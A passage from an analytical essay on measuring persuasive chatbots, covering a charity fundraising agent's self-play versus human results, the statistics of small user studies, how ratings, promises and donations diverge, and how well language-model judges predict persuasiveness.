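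The comparison is inconclusive for stated intent. With rollouts, 45% of simulated persuadees said they would donate, up from 38%. The closest survey questions were whether the agent was convincing, whether the student's desire to donate had grown and whether they would donate in the future. Answers to these didn't differ significantly between groups, but students gave them after the conversation, whereas a persuadee makes a pledge to the persuader during it. The researchers had a classifier for pledges, but the paper doesn't report using it on what the students said.

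The students, however, were more willing to use the baseline again than the rollout agent. This doesn't contradict the self-play results, because self-play didn't measure willingness to reuse the agent. But a developer who had only the self-play table would have concluded that the rollout agent was better on every measure and released it.

### What willingness to use an agent again measures

"Would you use the chatbot again?" is a slightly odd question to ask about a fundraiser, because a fundraiser approaches people, whereas people go to something like a search engine when they want something from it. A student could find the agent pleasant and persuasive, decide to donate, and see no reason to have the conversation twice. The answer is also only an intention, like a pledge, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone returned.

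On the other hand, the question picks up anything that made the experience good or bad, including things the researchers didn't think to ask about, like boredom. Whether people come back can also greatly affect how much money is raised. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent contacts each supporter monthly until they stop replying. If 38% of conversations bring in a gift and 80% of people stay for the next conversation, each supporter gives $0.38/(1-0.80) = 1.9$ times on average. Raising the rate of giving to 45% would not increase that average if the share who stay fell to about 76%. A metric that covers only one conversation would record only the higher rate of giving.

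Persuasion researchers don't usually treat willingness to talk to the system again as a separate outcome. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) sort the success measures of the studies they survey into six types, including attitude change, perceived effectiveness, and behavioural intent and action. None of the types is specific to willingness to talk again. That may be reasonable for a one-off appeal, but it leaves few results to compare with those of Sanders and colleagues.

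### Why people might have wanted the agent less

**Slow replies.** The most obvious difference between the two versions is the wait for rollouts, which took 5 to 10 seconds per reply, or up to two and a half minutes over 15 turns. The students' speed ratings show that they noticed. The paper prints only some of their comments, and none of those mentions slowness, though one just says "Annoying" without giving a reason.

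A transcript doesn't record how long the person waited, and in self-play nobody waits. If the delay put the students off, no metric computed from the text alone could have detected the problem, and the sentiment score may have been accurate about the wording. But the metrics failed to detect a problem that was in the transcript if the students were put off by the wording.

A third group, talking to the baseline with an artificial delay, would have distinguished between these possibilities. Reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 people per group. $5 gift cards for three groups of that size would cost $960.

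Sanders and colleagues looked for reasons in the written feedback. Two students in the rollout group gave the agent 1 out of 5 on whether they would use it again. One wrote that it "tends to repeat itself" and gave superficial information. The other said it "talked in circles a lot" and gave vague answers.

Rollouts could plausibly make this worse, since a pleasant, generic reply may often score best. Another student in the rollout group complained that the agent had tried to end the chat with "have a good one!" after only a few turns. A sentiment classifier would probably rate that line very positive, though it was part of what annoyed the student.

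However, the baseline drew similar complaints. One student called it "incredibly shallow", and another wrote that it often refused to answer questions. Survey ratings of consistency, text quality and valuable information did not differ significantly between the groups. Sanders and colleagues attributed most of these problems to DialoGPT's small size, which would affect both versions.

The researchers are most interested in the possibility that people felt pressured to donate. One student felt that the rollout agent was trying to "force the conversation into the direction of charity and donation". This would also fit a 2017 negotiation study by Lewis and colleagues, in which people walked away without a deal more often when the agent used rollouts or reinforcement learning.

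The evidence from the students is mixed, though. The bluntest complaint about pressure came from a student in the baseline group, who wrote that the agent "really doesn't back down from a 'no'" and gave the group's only 1 out of 5 for using it again. But the groups didn't differ significantly on the survey item directly about pressure, or on those about dishonesty, good intentions and trust. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a larger or more targeted study. With 14 people per group, the true difference in felt pressure could be almost 0.8 standard deviations away from the one the survey found, so the survey doesn't rule out a real difference in pressure.

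The comments are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose which ones to print by looking for low ratings and low sentiment, so the printed comments are unrepresentative by design. They scored the comments' sentiment with the same kind of tweet classifier as in the self-play test. The average was −0.477 in the rollout group and −0.358 in the baseline group, which they describe as in line with the lower desire to use the agent again. But scores varied so much within each group that a t-test on these figures gives a p-value of around 0.47, so a gap this size would be unremarkable even if the groups felt the same. A negative comment also doesn't necessarily mean that someone won't return. One baseline student, whose comment about the agent's reaction to "no" scored −0.806, gave 4 out of 5 for using it again.

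Students in the rollout group started with more chatbot experience than the other group (an average of 4.33 against 3.87) and less satisfaction with chatbots (3.13 against 3.47). The paper reports neither random assignment nor any adjustment for these differences. People who already think less of chatbots may be less inclined to use one again. The satisfaction gap is about 0.38 standard deviations, so if past satisfaction correlated at 0.5 with willingness to use the agent again, it would account for roughly 0.19 of the 0.87 difference in willingness. Removing that small part would raise the one-sided p-value from 0.015 to about 0.04, just below the 5% level.

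Of these explanations, the delay seems the most likely to have contributed, because it is the only one for which the groups clearly differed in the survey. This is weak evidence, and several causes could have acted together.

### What 28 questionnaires can support

The researchers tested 19 questions and highlighted the ones with low p-values. If the rollouts had made no difference to anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

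$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

The Bonferroni correction, a common one, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. The p-values for using the agent again, friendliness and confidence are all well above this. The paper reports the p-value for speed only as below 0.01, so it may or may not pass.

The tests aren't independent, since each student answered all 19 questions and someone who liked the agent would probably rate it higher on most of them. Correlated answers make a false positive less likely to occur at all, but when one does occur, others are more likely too. Friendliness and confidence therefore shouldn't count as two independent confirmations of the sentiment result. The correlation can't explain why friendliness rose while willingness to use the agent again fell, because it would normally push both in the same direction.

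The direction of the tests is also puzzling. According to the paper, each test checked for a higher or a lower score in the rollout group, depending on which is better for that question. More willingness to use the agent again is presumably better, so by this rule the test should have been whether the rollout group scored higher, which would have given a p-value of 0.985. The paper instead reports a test of whether it scored lower, with a p-value of 0.015. The paper also tests for a lower score on response speed, although there the researchers had good reason to expect one.

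If the researchers chose the direction of each test after seeing the data, the p-values should be doubled, to 0.03 for using the agent again, 0.07 for friendliness and 0.10 for confidence. A one-sided test is arguably appropriate for friendliness, because self-play had predicted a friendlier agent, and that p-value would then stay at 0.036. Even so, the evidence that people found the agent friendlier is no stronger than the evidence that they were less willing to use it again, so it would be inconsistent to accept the first finding because it supports the metric and dismiss the second as noise.

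Then there is the size of the groups. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference has to be about

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{14}} \approx 1.06$$

standard deviations. One-sided tests are a little more sensitive, but the figure is still close to one. A difference of half a standard deviation, which would be well worth having in a persuasive agent, would reach significance only a little more than a third of the time. So the 15 questions without a significant result can't be read as 15 respects in which the agents were the same.

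Small groups also make the significant results look too big. With 14 people in each, no difference below about 0.65 standard deviations can reach the 5% level, so a smaller true effect can only be detected when chance exaggerates it. The 95% interval for the difference in willingness to use the agent again runs from about 0.1 to 1.6 standard deviations. Taken alone, this question supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but the interval is too wide to show much about its size.

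For stated intent, the study was never going to be informative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 38% to 45%, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.38(1-0.38) + 0.45(1-0.45)\big]}{(0.45-0.38)^2} \approx 770$$

In groups of 14, the expected difference is one pledge. Sanders and colleagues could detect the change in self-play because simulated conversations needed only computing time. That is the main attraction of self-play, but it also means a typical human study is far too small to check its subtler results.

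Finally, the study compares only two agents, which is too few for a meaningful correlation between the automatic metrics and human ratings. Sentiment and friendliness moved in the same direction in this one comparison, but that would happen half the time by chance.

LACAI's *dialogue-human-eval*, the code release for the study, includes the students' survey results, so one could check whether the students who found the agent slow were also the ones who didn't want to use it again. With 28 students, a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to be significant. Such a correlation could support the delay explanation but wouldn't prove it, because a student who disliked the agent for some other reason might also have judged its speed more harshly.

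### Later studies of the same task

A search found no replication with current models. In some later studies, people talked to newer agents about the same charity, but the researchers asked them different questions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 people talk to agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and some of these agents asked for donations to Save the Children. Participants then rated how persuasive, ethical and engaging their agent was, how well it filled its role, and how much autonomy it left them. The researchers don't describe a measure of willingness to use the agent again. The payments were simulated, and participants knew this.

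The closest comparison is an agent that plans ahead much like the one with rollouts. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to simulate several possible continuations before each reply. To estimate how well a continuation was going, they ended it with a direct request for a donation and had the model generate the persuadee's answer ten times. They scored the answers from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation, so the planner was in effect optimising a simulated persuadee's stated intent.

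In the automatic test, ChatGPT acted as a judge and preferred the planned replies to unplanned ones in 58% of comparisons, with the settings that the researchers later used with people. Crowd workers then talked to one of three chatbots: one with the planner, one using ChatGPT without it, and one following rules written by experts. On a five-point scale, the averages for the first two were:

| | With planner (40 people) | ChatGPT without planner (35 people) |
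|---|---|---|
| Increased my intention to donate | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Convincing | 4.38 | 4.10 |
| Natural | 4.38 | 4.03 |
| Manipulative | 2.29 | 2.96 |

The human ratings differed in the same direction as the automatic test results. The paper marks all four differences as significant at the 1% level. A t-test on the printed averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.007 for the intention to donate, but 0.04 for manipulativeness and 0.08 for convincingness, so the evidence for the last two differences is weaker than the paper suggests.

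These results bear on two of the explanations for the students' reluctance. Planning ahead evidently doesn't have to make an agent pushy. This planner asked for a donation less often than plain ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often later, and people found it less manipulative. People also liked the planner's replies even though each took about 35 seconds, several times longer than the rollouts took. But the students at Rensselaer had also rated the slower agent friendlier, and they still didn't want to use it again. Yu and colleagues didn't ask whether people would use the planner again.

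Of the 216 people who took part, 74 didn't finish the survey, and the paper doesn't break this number down by chatbot. If the long waits drove more people away from the planner, its ratings would come only from those patient enough to stay.

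## Ratings, promises and donations: how far human measures agree

Students found the charity agent with rollouts friendlier than its baseline but were less willing to use it again, so a metric that matched their judgement of friendliness would not have matched their willingness to reuse it. The same problem arises with other human measures, because no metric can match people's ratings, promises and actions if these disagree.

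### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

The easiest way to find out which of two messages is more persuasive is to ask people how convincing they find each one. Designers of health campaigns often do this with draft advertisements and run the version with the higher rating. In a 2018 review, the communication researcher O'Keefe tested whether this picks the more persuasive version, using 151 comparisons between two messages. Each comparison had data on perceived persuasiveness and actual persuasiveness, meaning the effect on outcomes such as attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

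The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of the comparisons. The difference from the 50% expected by chance was not statistically significant. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 66%. Ratings may therefore predict the more effective message slightly better than chance, but they are unlikely to be right much more than two-thirds of the time.

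One reason is that most messages differ little in their effects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* cites a set of 206 effects from earlier meta-analyses with a median correlation of 0.11, equivalent to a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two messages. If a study shows each message to 50 people, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.2, and the better message comes out ahead only about 86% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would therefore look wrong in about one study out of seven. Correcting for this would raise the hit rate only from 58% to about 61%, so noise in the outcomes doesn't explain much of the failure, though noise in the ratings may explain more.

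The review drew several replies. Cappella defended the ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness, and Davis and Duke cited evidence that public health campaigns work in the real world. But a successful campaign doesn't show that the top-rated version was the best unless someone also ran the rejected ones.

Defenders of perceived-effectiveness ratings can also cite many positive correlations. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases, after correcting for measurement noise. Noar and colleagues' later meta-analysis of anti-smoking messages found that perceived effectiveness correlated less strongly with intention to quit (0.26) and quitting behaviour (0.20).

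These correlations can coexist with a hit rate near 50% because they compare people, whereas a campaign designer needs to compare messages. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the other, just as a metric can rank conversations well but agents badly. O'Keefe treated correlations between people as relevant evidence in the 2018 review, but later called this reasoning "simply wrong". When O'Keefe instead correlated the messages' average ratings with their average effects, the mean correlation across 35 studies was −0.05.

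O'Keefe suggests that the ratings may measure how ready people already are to change. A smoker who has set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and then quit on schedule, while a committed smoker dismisses it and keeps smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advertisement had no effect on either smoker. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* instead found more support for the idea that finding a message effective leads to persuasion, using statistical models of two datasets of about 200 people each, on messages that appeal to fear. However, both datasets recorded people's answers at a single time, so the order of events was inferred from the models rather than observed. Even if finding a message effective does help persuade individuals, the ratings could still rank messages badly.

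Researchers still use the ratings as a substitute for measured effects. *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, a 2023 experiment on vaccination messages, describes perceived effectiveness as a validated, strong predictor of intention and behaviour. Even software that perfectly predicted how persuasive people would find a conversation would choose the more effective agent no more often than people's ratings do. O'Keefe's 58% figure comes from research on testing messages, so the rate for whole conversations could be higher or lower.

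### Promises and donations

A promise to donate seems closer to the outcome than a rating, but the Persuasion For Good data contain many broken promises. Wang and colleagues looked at the 236 persuadees in the annotated conversations who agreed to donate, and compared what they had said with what they privately entered afterwards:

| What they gave | Persuadees | Share of 236 |
|---|---|---|
| The amount they had promised | 119 | 50% |
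| Less than they had promised | 22 | 9% |
| Nothing | 88 | 37% |
| More than they had promised | 7 | 3% |

The first row is the remainder after subtracting the other three. The paper reports that 43% gave nothing and 11% gave less than they promised, percentages that would fit a total of about 205 people. So either 37% or 43% of promises brought in no money, depending on which of the paper's figures is right.

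Some persuadees may have made these promises to finish the task. Wang and colleagues encouraged each pair to keep talking until they reached an agreement, and after the required ten turns a persuadee could reach one by saying yes. More agreeable people seemed more likely to keep their promises, but this result wasn't statistically significant.

If the 236 people who promised to donate came from all 300 annotated conversations, software that recognised every promise correctly would report a success rate of 79%. Only 148 of them, or 49% of the 300, gave anything.

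Most people who promised money gave some, which is probably why the charity agent's intent classifier could be trained on donations and still identify promises. But more than a third of promises led to no donation, so the classifier's accuracy on donations can't be inferred from its accuracy on promises. The broken promises that Sanders and colleagues filtered out before training their progression function were not rare.

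Promises may still be useful for comparing two agents. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* brings together 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Even if people break many of their promises, the agent that gets more promises will also get more donations, as long as people keep the same share of their promises to both agents.

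The share of people who donate a different amount from the one they promised may vary between agents. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, had 790 people talk to a chatbot that asked for donations to Save the Children. Participants who thought they were talking to a human had roughly double the odds of giving a different amount from the one they had stated (p < 0.01). The researchers suggest that people feel pressure to appear generous in front of another person but not in front of a bot. If so, an agent that seemed more human could collect more promises partly because people wanted to appear generous.

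In the charity agent's self-play test, stated intent to donate rose from 38% to 45%, but a fairly small drop in the share of promises kept would cancel a gain like that. If people kept 74% of their promises to the older agent and 63% of their promises to the newer one, about 28% of conversations with either agent would end in a donation. A developer can't check this without collecting some real donations.

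### Liking the agent and being moved by it

Shi and colleagues also measured whether a good impression of the chatbot was associated with donating. They randomly varied the name displayed before each of the chatbot's messages, either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", and whether it opened the conversation with personal questions such as "Do you have kids?", questions about charity, both, or neither. The chatbot then made a fixed series of appeals. Afterwards, participants rated it on seven qualities and privately chose how much of their $2 payment to donate.

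Overall, 45% of participants donated, and the different openings had no significant effect on donations across the whole group. People rated the conversation as slightly more natural when Jessie was labelled a bot, but the name did not affect the other six ratings. Many participants ignored the label. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36% thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34% of those who saw only "Jessie".

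Whether people donated was more closely related to their beliefs about Jessie's identity than to the label. Those who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate and rated the chatbot higher on all seven qualities, so ratings and donations agreed in this comparison. But Shi and colleagues couldn't randomly assign beliefs. Enjoying the conversation may have led some people both to conclude that Jessie was human and to donate, even if the belief itself had no effect on donating.

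The researchers then looked only at participants who believed the label they saw, about 390 people if the two groups were of similar size. The correlations between each rating and donating were:

| Rating | Correlation with donating |
|---|---|
| Competence | 0.20 |
| Warmth | 0.17 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.15 |
| Naturalness | 0.13 |
| Sincerity | 0.12 |
| Confidence | 0.08 |
| Engagement | 0.03 |

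Only the correlations for competence and warmth were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Persuasiveness would probably have been significant if tested alone, but its correlation was weak. A yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a rating scale. The maximum is about 0.8 when the outcome is evenly split and the ratings are bell-shaped, and all of these correlations are far below that.

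The ratings correlated much more strongly with one another than with the donations. Correlations between ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, and the highest was between warmth and sincerity. A metric could therefore seem strongly validated because it matched several ratings, yet predict poorly who gave money. In these data, a metric that perfectly reproduced the persuasiveness ratings would correlate with donating at 0.15.

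Farag, Brand and colleagues (2023), in *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, found similarly weak relations with a different outcome. They wanted a chatbot to make people more understanding of views they disagreed with, without necessarily changing their minds. Before and after discussing veganism, Brexit or COVID-19 vaccination, participants rated how far they agreed that people on the other side had good reasons for their position, on a seven-point scale.

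In the first version of the study, postgraduate students secretly played the chatbot, using a database of arguments. The researchers compared the change in people's answers with features of these conversations, including their length, the share of questions, the use of arguments from the database and several signs of politeness. All the correlations were weak. The strongest were 0.18 for positive words and −0.18 for phrasings such as "would you agree that...".

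People's ratings of the conversation did no better. The change in their view of the other side's reasons correlated at 0.16 with how persuasive they found the conversation, at 0.01 with how enjoyable it was and at −0.01 with how engaging it was. The correlation with finding it too complicated was slightly stronger but negative, at −0.19. With 120 usable conversations, the 95% interval for the persuasiveness correlation runs from about −0.02 to 0.33. More than half of the participants didn't change their answer, which leaves little variation for any rating to predict. Even so, these results make a strong relation unlikely.

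Farag and colleagues then tested two real chatbots. One drew on Wikipedia, and the other used the database of arguments and learned from the students' conversations. They also included a control chatbot that talked about holidays:

| | Persuasive (1–7) | Enjoyable (1–7) | Average change in "good reasons" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students playing the chatbot | 4.92 | 6.05 | 0.35 |
| Argument chatbot | 4.33 | 5.13 | 0.22 |
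| Wikipedia chatbot | 3.71 | 4.77 | 0.23 |
| Holiday chatbot (control) | 3.16 | 4.24 | 0.08 |

Across the four rows, persuasiveness ratings correlate with the change in people's answers at 0.93, mostly because the control's results were low and the students' were high. Of the two chatbots a developer might have to choose between, people rated the argument chatbot significantly better on eight of eleven qualities, but their answers changed by the same amount with both.

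That tie is imprecise. With 150 conversations per chatbot, the true difference could be nearly 0.2 points in either direction, more than either chatbot's advantage over the control. Farag and colleagues also argue that opening someone's mind is a different goal from persuading them, so one shouldn't expect persuasiveness ratings to measure it perfectly. Their study supports the narrower conclusion that a much more pleasant chatbot need not move people any further. They still think the ratings matter, because participants had to stay for at least ten minutes, whereas people outside a study can leave a chatbot they don't enjoy.

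### Attitudes and donations with current models

The chatbots in these studies were much weaker than current models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three measured attitudes and the fourth measured donations.

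The researchers measured attitudes by asking participants to rate their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. They randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation about a non-political topic, and didn't tell them whether their partner was human. Compared with the control group, randomly chosen crowd workers shifted attitudes by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13.

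In the donation experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from the same firm as those in one of the attitude experiments, which allows a rough comparison:

| | Attitude shift (points out of 100) | Donation (pence out of £1) |
|---|---|---|
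| Canvassers, compared with control | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| AI, compared with control | 12.8 | 21.3 |
| AI's lead over canvassers | 5.9 | 14.7 |

The AI had a larger effect than the canvassers on both attitudes and donations, and the 95% intervals for both differences are well above zero. The canvassers had slightly more than half of the AI's effect on attitudes but less than a third of its effect on donations, so the size of the AI's lead depends on the measure. The two results come from different participants talking about different subjects, so nobody can check whether the people whose attitudes changed most were the ones who donated.

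The AI also used a different strategy in each case. In the attitude experiments, the researchers told the models to provide a lot of information. An earlier study by several of the same researchers had found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. So for the donation experiment, the researchers told Claude to explain what individual gifts achieve. The results show that a current model can change attitudes and raise money when it has a suitable strategy for each, but not that the strategy that changes attitudes most would also raise the most money.

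Hackenburg and colleagues used software to count the factual claims that persuaders made in each conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in attitude change, an extremely good result for an automatic indicator. This result could easily mislead a developer, because a fundraiser who adopted the indicator would reward the dense conversations that were less effective at prompting action in the earlier study.

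Even the same set of donations can look different depending on how it is scored. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, while the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher. Shi and colleagues counted only whether people gave, and a classifier that looks for promises also leaves out the amount. Such a measure would have missed most of the AI's advantage.

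The AI won the donation experiment, and participants afterwards also rated it higher than the canvassers on all 14 statements about persuasive techniques. The ratings were less informative about how it had won. Its largest lead was for helping people form a concrete plan to donate (15.0 points), followed by building up their commitment in steps (12.6). It led by 10.3 points for explaining the impact of gifts, the strategy the researchers had told it to use. The researchers acknowledge that people who felt convinced may have rated everything higher.

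An experiment with the debaters shows more clearly which ratings change along with persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its average message from 294 words to 55 and made people wait about 92 seconds for a reply. Its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, and enjoyment fell by 6.4, but the rating for seeming human rose by 7.5. The AI therefore became less persuasive as it seemed more human, whereas in Shi and colleagues' study, people who thought the chatbot was human donated more. This makes human-likeness an unreliable sign of persuasion, although Shi and colleagues measured donations and this experiment measured attitudes.

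People's sense of having learned something is also a poor measure of whether the information was true, since inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with it as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. In the conversations they could follow up, 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after their conversation, people from the donation experiment received another £1 and chose again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second gift, and the AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence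 (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0). A charity that wants regular donors would need to measure later gifts directly, because the large difference in the first gift was almost no guide to the second.

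## Language models and text features as judges of persuasiveness

Many developers ask a language model how persuasive a text is instead of measuring donations or changes of opinion. Published results on how well these models judge persuasiveness vary, and much of the variation comes from what researchers compared the models with. One model matched people's majority choice 72% of the time, while eight others did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether someone had changed their mind.

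### What a judge predicts

The simplest way to use a judge is to have it rate one text at a time, for example from 1 to 7. Researchers can then compare its ratings with human scores for the same texts. *SAD* (2026) trains a judge on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The judge predicts how many votes each argument received, and the best version's scores correlate with the votes at 0.71. But votes show what the forum's readers liked, not whether the original poster changed their mind. The judge's input also includes the topic and the earlier discussion, so some of its accuracy may come from recognising popular topics.

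A pairwise judge reads two texts and chooses the more persuasive one, so it does not have to use a rating scale consistently. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) describes a model trained on people's comparisons of a text with a paraphrase of it. People chose the more persuasive version and said whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive, and the model learned to predict this difference. Both the people and the model judged how persuasive the wording looked.

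Other judges predict how a reader's opinion will change. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), the model receives a claim, an argument and a reader's initial agreement with the claim on a seven-point scale, and predicts the reader's final agreement. Most people's ratings hardly change, so a model could look accurate by copying the initial rating without judging the argument. It is therefore better to test how well the model predicts the change itself.

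### Anthropic's early attempt

The data for that task came from an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in April 2024. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it written by a person or by a version of Anthropic's model Claude, and rated the claim again. Three people did this for each argument, and their average change in agreement was the argument's persuasiveness score.

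Anthropic also tried using models in place of human participants, but *Measuring model persuasiveness* reports that the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". The article gives no correlation coefficient, so it's unclear how weak the correlation was. It suggests that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

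Another possible reason is that the human scores were very noisy. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same data to test how well one participant's change in rating predicts another's. Among 795 pairs of people who read the same argument and gave the same initial rating, one person's change explained only 4.2% of the variation in the other's, a correlation of about 0.2.

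If that correlation holds for the whole dataset, the average of three people's changes has a reliability of

$$\frac{3 \times 0.205}{1 + 2 \times 0.205} \approx 0.44$$

A perfect judge would then have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.44} \approx 0.66$ with these averages, and a judge with a true correlation of 0.5 would have a measured correlation of 0.33. Anthropic's models may therefore have been better judges than their measured correlations suggest.

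The post also tests three language models on the same number of ratings and finds that they predict people's ratings nearly as well as people predict each other's, though that isn't a high standard. Rounded to whole points, the models' predictions were right 51%, 43% and 53% of the time, while always predicting "no change" would have been right for about 65% of the human pairs.

### Predicting whether a poster changed their mind

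In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a more direct record of persuasion. When a reply on ChangeMyView changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta" symbol. They took replies that had earned a delta without further discussion and paired each with a randomly chosen non-delta reply to the same post, which produced 3,016 pairs.

Eight models then judged all 6,032 replies one at a time. In the main test, each model was told that it had written the original post, shown a reply and asked whether the reply had changed its view. Agreement with the posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested.

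These figures are easy to convert into accuracy. Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so a judge that guesses will be right half the time, however often it says "yes". If $a$ is the judge's accuracy, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2a - 1$$

GPT-5.5 was therefore right 59% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 54%.

The models differed much more in how often they reported a change of mind. Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which the model acted as an outside observer, predicting whether the poster would change their view. The wording was otherwise nearly the same. The published error rates imply the following:

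| Judge | Replies labelled as changing the poster's mind | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 33% | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as the poster | 80% | 54% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as an observer | 20% | 53% |
| Posters' own deltas | 50% | – |

An evaluation with one of these judges could produce a success rate of 80% or 20% for the same arguments, depending on whether the instructions used "you" or "the poster", so the percentage means little on its own. A developer could still compare two agents by keeping the judge and instructions the same, but the judge is right only slightly more than half the time.

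Using several models doesn't solve the problem. The kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, all higher than any model's agreement with the posters. The lowest, between GLM-4.7 and Gemini, understates how similar their judgements were. Because they answered "yes" at such different rates, their kappa couldn't have exceeded about 0.22, so Gemini must have accepted nearly every reply that GLM accepted. Models that make the same mistakes will agree on wrong answers, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right.

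The low kappas don't prove that the models are bad judges. Chen and colleagues point out that a reply without a delta may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. The poster may also never have read some of the other replies that didn't get one. The models were given no information about the poster beyond the post. Most importantly, the researchers didn't have people attempt the same task, so there is no human accuracy to compare with 59%. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that, on a different set of online debates, models were about as good as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and that combining several models' predictions beat human performance. The kappas may be low because it is hard to predict a stranger's change of mind from one reply.

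### Cues that people and models weigh differently

Chen and colleagues used regressions to find which features of a reply were associated with a delta from the poster and which with a "yes" from the models. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with more changes of mind, and a ratio below 1 means fewer:

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
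| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Uses different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Lists or similar formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

Posters and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. They differed most clearly on vocabulary. Replies that introduced new words, and so probably new ideas, were more likely to change a poster's mind, but the models were less likely to judge them persuasive. An agent trained to score well with such a judge might learn to stay close to what the user had already said.

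The odds ratios for formatting are almost identical for models and posters, although the paper's abstract also says that models favour formatting. Only the result for models was statistically significant, but the result for posters just missed the threshold. This difference in significance is unsurprising, because the regression for models pools eight judgements of every reply and can detect smaller effects.

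The paper also draws conclusions from features of the original post, such as that models are disproportionately resistant when the post is long. The design can't support this comparison with people, because every post contributes equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies. A post's length therefore can't predict the human outcome except through its relation to features of the replies. The data show that models responded to post length, but they don't show whether people do.

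The researchers also had GPT-5.1 label each reply's use of logic, emotion and credibility. Posters had given deltas to 42% of the replies that relied only on emotion, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. These replies make up just 1.0% of the dataset, or about 60 in total, so the 95% interval for the 42% figure is roughly 29% to 54%. This is some evidence that models undervalue purely emotional appeals, but it doesn't show by how much.

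The evidence on credibility comes from more replies, about 900 that combined all three kinds of appeal. Of these, 57% had earned a delta, while the models accepted 66% on average. Some models accept most replies of any kind, though, so the gap isn't all due to credibility.

### Predicting which argument people prefer

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) report the 72% result in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. Their system writes arguments by choosing a topic and a rhetorical structure for each step, and a language-model judge compares the finished arguments in pairs. To test GPT-5-mini, one of the judges they used, the researchers asked 288 people to choose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged ten of 50 pairs, so each pair received about 58 choices.

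The judge chose the same argument as the human majority in 72.0% of pairs. Two people looking at the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. The gap between the two percentages does not show that the judge was far better than a person, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between two individuals.

To compare them fairly, suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular argument in every pair. Two randomly chosen people then agree with probability

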